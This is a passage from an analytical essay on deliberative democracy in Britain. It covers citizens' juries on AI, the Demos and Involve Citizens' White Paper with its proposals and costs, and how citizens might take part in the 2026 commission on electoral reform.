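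The sponsor's control over the question is harder to deal with. The ICO asked jurors to compare three AI systems, but not whether the justice system should use AI on offenders at all. In its literature review for the 2020 study, the Open Rights Group warns that sponsors can use mini-publics to legitimise decisions they have already made. The group had an interest of its own, since it campaigns on data rights. It also helped to write the opening statements on how far to regulate the use of data, though several of these favoured looser rules.

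Letting participants add their own statements is only a partial safeguard. None of them raised the possibility of regulating how campaigns commission data services, and Smith and colleagues concede that a prompt might have opened a new line of discussion. An advisory group of people who disagree with one another, like those that oversee many citizens' assemblies, would be more likely to notice such a gap before the event.

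Even a well-designed jury has no power over the companies that make the technology. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI isn't a statutory code, so organisations can depart from it if they obey data protection law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. A jury might persuade an employer to explain every rejection, but the employer's software supplier might not provide the information needed to do so.

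The problem is greater internationally, because a company can serve British users from abroad. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Demos published a paper on democracy in the age of AI that October. The campaign is still trying to win citizens a place in these talks, so it can't yet provide much evidence of what they would achieve.

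Expert advice doesn't bind companies either, so this is no reason to prefer experts to citizens. In both cases a government has to turn the advice into law. A jury may make that easier if ministers fear the public's reaction, but it will help much less if they are more worried about driving away investment and already know that voters want stricter rules.

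## The Citizens' White Paper and whether government would act on it

Demos and Involve published the *Citizens' White Paper* within weeks of Labour's election victory in July 2024, hoping the new ministers would adopt it. They borrowed the name from the white papers in which British governments set out policies they mean to carry out. The paper, by Levin and colleagues, calls for participatory policymaking, which means building citizen participation into the ordinary stages of government policy work.

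The Citizens' White Paper traces bad policy to four faults in Whitehall. Policymakers are remote from the people they affect, and only 12 per cent of permanent secretaries and directors general, the top two grades of the civil service, work outside London. Officials and even ministers feel they have no power to try anything new, partly because they fear hostile headlines. They take advice from a small circle of familiar organisations. They also change jobs too often, and Britain had five chancellors between 2019 and 2024. A group of citizens could help with the remoteness and narrow advice, but could do little about the turnover that Mabbett partly blames for the lack of progress on housing for older people.

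The team interviewed seven former or shadow ministers and ten current or former senior civil servants, ran a workshop for 14 more officials, and held discussions with 34 members of the public. Over two and a half days, 22 academics, policymakers and practitioners then designed most of the proposals. Although the plan is for making policy with the public, Levin and colleagues list no ordinary citizens among the 22.

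### Would people take part?

The June 2024 poll asked people to imagine a letter from the government inviting them to spend a few evenings discussing a public issue, with a payment and help with travel and care costs. Sixty-three per cent said they would be likely to accept.

The comparison with voting comes from the charity Involve's announcement of the paper, *New Citizens’ White Paper calls for greater Public Participation in Policy Making*, which sets the 63 per cent against a 52 per cent turnout at the 2024 general election. The white paper gives turnout as 59.8 per cent. Patel and Valgarðsson (2024) explain the gap in *Half of us*, a study for the think tank IPPR. They estimate that 59.9 per cent of registered voters cast a ballot, but only 52.8 per cent of everyone old enough to vote, because millions of adults are not on the register.

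Involve doesn't explain its choice, but the lower figure is the better match for a poll of all adults. It also makes the result more impressive, with a lead of 11 points instead of three. With either figure, Involve is comparing what people say they would do with what voters did. Most people ignore real invitations, which also require days rather than a few evenings.

Two other results are more useful. Among people who did not plan to vote, 43 per cent said they would be likely to accept an invitation, so invitations might involve some people who do not vote. The pollsters also described an imaginary government decision to two groups. In the group that heard a citizens' assembly had informed the decision, 44 per cent trusted the government to act in the country's best interests, compared with 35 per cent in the group that heard of no public involvement. But these respondents had just read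 about the assembly, whereas most voters never hear of a real one.

### When to ask the public, and how

Levin and colleagues recommend citizen participation for moral questions, for problems that politicians have avoided because any solution requires sacrifice, and for policies that depend on knowing how people live, but not for every policy. They say ministers must still have a real choice to make and must promise to respond. Among the public, 74 per cent thought people should have a say on public services, but only 45 per cent thought so about defence and international affairs.

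The Citizens' White Paper suggests different methods for different questions. For the use of AI and big data in healthcare, it suggests a citizens' assembly to set principles, followed by a poll to test the assembly's recommendations on the wider public, which would take six to eight months in all. To find out what stops young people getting mental health care, it suggests a citizens' jury of young people, which would take four to five months. To improve trust between police and residents, it suggests a process of three to four months, with informal community conversations in several areas and interviews with officers before both sides meet to design solutions.

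The Citizens' White Paper recommends citizens' panels for long reforms, such as those to the NHS, and deliberative workshops, which are looser and often shorter than citizens' juries, for everyday policy choices. It leaves out Polis because the tool doesn't yet allow real discussion.

Their nine proposals would spread these methods across government and Parliament:

| Proposal | Timetable | Estimated cost |
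|---|---|---|
| A citizens' panel for each of Labour's five "missions" | Announce in first 100 days, start in year 1 | £8m–£12m |
| A standing pool of 2,500 people from which to recruit | Announce in first 100 days, start in year 1 | £0.5m–£0.7m |
| A central team of experts in participation | Announce in first 100 days, start in year 1 | £1.5m |
| At least three national citizens' assemblies | First in year 1, others before the next election | £2.4m–£3.6m |
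| Training, senior champions and participation projects in departments | From year 1 | £7.9m–£11.8m |
| Citizens in select committee inquiries | From year 1 | £0.8m |
| A duty to consider participation when preparing a bill | From year 3 | No extra cost |
| Citizens' reviews of how laws have worked | From year 3 | £0.8m |
| An independent body to set standards | Advisory board in year 1, permanent body later | Not estimated |

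The panels are the most ambitious proposal. Labour had organised its programme around five missions, such as economic growth and cutting crime, each with a board to coordinate departments. Each board would get a panel of 100 people, chosen by sortition, who would meet for 16 days a year to help set priorities and work through trade-offs. Organisers would replace members in stages to keep them from becoming "mini civil servants".

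The duty to consider participation would cost the least and might change more than the other proposals. Before a bill could reach Parliament, officials would have to show a cabinet committee how they had involved the public, or explain why they hadn't. The danger is that officials would treat the explanation as a formality.

Levin and colleagues put the first-year cost at £21.9 million to £31.2 million. This rough estimate includes all three assemblies and the reviews of laws, most of which would come later, but not the standards body. They would find the money in existing consultation and research budgets. The higher figure is less than 6 per cent of the £533 million that civil departments spent on policy research in 2022.

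### What the plan shares with Mackenzie's case

Like Mackenzie, Levin and colleagues think that policymakers are out of touch and that ordinary people can handle hard trade-offs, and they too cite the long wait for a first Universal Credit payment. They also expect participation to improve policy, make decisions more legitimate and strengthen citizens. But they credit most of their proposals to the design workshop, so the overlap doesn't show that Mackenzie influenced them.

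The Citizens' White Paper mainly adds practical detail. An official whom Mackenzie had persuaded would still need to know whom to recruit, how long to allow and what to spend. The paper also offers an answer to the worry that citizens would simply ask for more staff and buildings, like the politicians Mackenzie criticises. One former minister predicted that a panel on education would demand more money and teachers, and never get as far as how schools teach reading. But members of Climate Assembly UK backed a ban on sales of new petrol cars and gas boilers by 2035, which is a real sacrifice, although it was 15 years away.

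The plan drops most of Mackenzie's attack on party politics. The panels would serve missions from one party's manifesto and could not change those missions. This makes the plan easier for a governing party to accept, but the plan does little about the partisanship that Mackenzie thinks divides citizens.

Levin and colleagues do have some evidence that deliberation can narrow such divisions. The National Centre for Social Research brought Leave and Remain voters together to discuss immigration after Brexit. The share of Leavers who thought immigration culturally enriching rose from 42 to 50 per cent. Among Remainers, support for making EU migrants apply to come rose from 38 to 63 per cent. Levin and colleagues don't report whether these changes lasted.

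The plan also drops the local side of collaborative democracy, in which everyday services such as clinics and jobcentres would build people's skills. Its standing pool would include only about one in 20,000 adults.

### Responsibility, mandate and control

Some former ministers worried that voters would see an assembly as a sign that politicians had no ideas or were avoiding responsibility. One pointed to devolution, where ministers gave powers away but the public still blamed them. Levin and colleagues reply that ministers would still make every final decision. The Prime Minister would have to answer an assembly's recommendations within three months, and the government would report on progress after 12 and 36 months.

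These rules make clear who is responsible, but a minister can still use an assembly to delay a decision. A six-month assembly followed by three months for a reply postpones the decision by nine months.

Critics also object that nobody elected the members, and that the House of Commons is already an assembly of citizens chosen to represent the public. The reply is that members would only advise. Yet Levin and colleagues also warn ministers that inviting advice and then disregarding it damages trust, which gives the members some power. That power is tolerable if ministers can refuse the advice in public and give their reasons. Trade associations and newspapers already have influence without being elected.

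A former minister raised the subtler problem that members stop being representative once they know more about the subject than other people do. This is true, but members are meant to learn about the subject. Their conclusions show what the public might think after hearing the evidence, so a government still has to persuade everyone else. In Ireland, 64 per cent of the assembly supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66.4 per cent of voters later chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Those were different questions, but the result suggests that the assembly's views were still close to the public's.

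The concern about who controls the agenda is harder to answer. Levin and colleagues want organisers to publish their briefing materials, in addition to having the independent facilitators and advisory group that assemblies usually have. Later, the Electoral Commission or a new body would set standards and carry out spot checks. But ministers would still choose the topic and decide what was out of scope. The permanent watchdog would also be set up last, though it might be needed most at the start. Involve and Demos both run deliberative events and could gain work from the plan, which is another reason to have an outside body judge quality.

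Levin and colleagues argue that failed policies cost far more than participation. They cite the Green Homes Grant, a £1.5 billion insulation and heating scheme that the government scrapped six months after its launch in 2020. Many small builders stayed away because accreditation was complicated and the scheme was short. As with Universal Credit, officials might have learned this by asking the people affected, without choosing participants by lottery.

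### Advice that nobody acts on

In the poll, 41 per cent of people said they would be less likely to take part because they thought the government would ignore them. This was by far the most common obstacle.

Levin and colleagues cite a 2023 climate assembly in Westminster, where the share of members who felt the council listened to them rose from 27 to 63 per cent. The assembly had 47 members, so the number rose from about 13 to about 30, and the figures measure how members felt, not what the council did next. Levin and Castell give better evidence from Paris in Civil Service World's *Involving the public in policymaking can help restore trust*, where they report that the city's citizens' assembly helped to develop a bill that became law.

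Levin, who directs Demos's participatory programmes, argues that deliberation has failed to deliver in Britain because of how the political system adopted it. In The New World's *How to reverse the democratic doom loop*, she describes a cycle in which people who feel unheard give up on politics, and politicians who feel distrusted avoid hard decisions or impose them from above. Government then performs worse and loses more trust. She proposes making participation as familiar as jury service, an approach Demos calls Everyday Democracy.

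A supporter could use her explanation to excuse any failure by saying that ministers adopted the method badly. The explanation needs support from cases where good adoption brought good results. Levin offers Taiwan, where she says trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 91 per cent ten years later, but much else changed in that period, including the governing party, which voters replaced in 2016.

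Melbourne is a more helpful case. In 2014 its council asked 42 randomly selected residents to advise on a ten-year financial plan, and took up most of their recommendations in some form. A later study found that the council's long habit of consulting residents had given decision-makers the confidence to act. The finding supports Levin's view that adoption matters. It also suggests that Whitehall, which mostly lacks this habit, could get much less from a similar panel.

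### What government has done since 2024

Levin describes a "quiet, tentative" increase in participation under Labour. Her examples are public engagement on the NHS ten-year plan and on special educational needs, a People's Panel on Digital ID, and Test, Learn and Grow. They do not include the five mission panels. When she wrote, the UK government had not formally committed to participation, although the Scottish government had.

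The digital ID panel shows how far ministers were willing to go in involving the public. Keir Starmer announced the scheme in September 2025 and met a huge backlash. Martin (2026) reports in *From 'Andy For Us' To 'Andy By Us'* that the government later arranged for 100 randomly selected people to contribute to its consultation. Ian Murray, the minister in charge, said the process helped tackle "anxiety and misinformation", and that members who still disagreed at least understood the policy.

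Murray's description could fit persuasion as well as advice. Levin and colleagues say a government should consult an assembly while it still has options open, but ministers had announced this scheme months earlier, so members had more chance to affect its design than to stop it. Josh Simons, who had overseen the policy, was open about such motives in 2024, before he became an MP. He said the political opportunities assemblies give politicians matter much more than any lasting legitimacy.

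Parliament has gone further on a more divisive subject, immigration. In March and May 2026 the Home Affairs Committee consulted 100 people about it in Leicester, Renfrewshire and North Tyneside. Its Conservative chair, Karen Bradley, wanted to hear from people who don't normally engage with policymaking. Demos ran the North Tyneside weekend, where Levin met George, a man in his sixties who had recently left Reform UK. George first called the event a tick-box exercise, but by the end, before the committee had done anything with his advice, he said such events should be part of the democratic process.

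### Citizens and the electoral reform commission

Supporters of deliberation had hopes for Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026. His ally Neal Lawson told Martin that something like a citizens' assembly could fit within a national commission on the voting system. Barber (2026) reported in *Campaigners hail ‘historic moment’ as Andy Burnham announces national commission* that Burnham announced the commission in late September. He has promised some form of proportional representation after the next election, which would bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes.

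Electoral reform is an unusually good subject for citizens to consider because MPs have a personal stake in the answer, and Compass' *The Case for Citizen-Led Electoral Reform* argues that citizens should lead the process for this reason. An all-party group of MPs had earlier proposed a commission involving both experts and citizens. Klemperer supports that proposal in *Why a "National Commission" is the way forward for electoral reform*. Politics Home's opinion article *Electoral reform needs citizens and MPs in the same room* (2026) argues that politicians shouldn't control the commission, but that it can't ignore them.

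Ireland tried that mixture in its Constitutional Convention, which began in 2012 and seated 66 citizens alongside 33 politicians. Voters approved its proposal for same-sex marriage in 2015. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, an assembly of randomly selected citizens, with no politicians, designed a new voting system in 2004, and 57.7 per cent of voters backed it the next year. But politicians usually decide what a reform needs to pass, and the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent, so the old system stayed.

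Burnham has said that changing the electoral system needs a mandate. Kieran (2026), in *Could This Be Burnham's Biggest Own Goal?*, replied that a commission could start without a mandate because it would only examine the options. In early December the government had not yet decided what role citizens would have. Platts (2026), in *How will the national commission on electoral reform work?*, says the commission's membership and chair are open questions, and that the government reportedly wants it to be "as non-partisan as possible". Ministers could meet that aim without including citizens, for example by appointing a panel of retired judges.

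Geoff Mulgan, the co-founder of Demos, doubts that a new voting system would be enough. He points out in *Democracy is stuck in the 19th century* (Mulgan, 2026) that countries with proportional representation have nearly all of Britain's political problems. He and Alex Fischer, a member of the Australian Resilient Democracy Network, had set out a broader programme in October in *Work in Progress*, a guest paper for Demos.

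Mulgan and Fischer draw on more than 50 democratic experiments from over 25 countries. According to Demos, they treat democracy as a system of connected functions, including elections, public services, scrutiny and citizen participation, and want governments to keep testing and improving all of them. They also call for investment in "cognitive infrastructure", meaning ways for a democracy to pool what its people know and make better decisions. They see both opportunities and risks in using AI for this.

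Demos is already trying AI to involve more people. Software could sort thousands of contributions far more cheaply than staff can, which would ease the objection about cost. But using software would not settle who controls the agenda, because someone would still have to choose the question and decide which contributions count, as the two moderators did in the Polis study.
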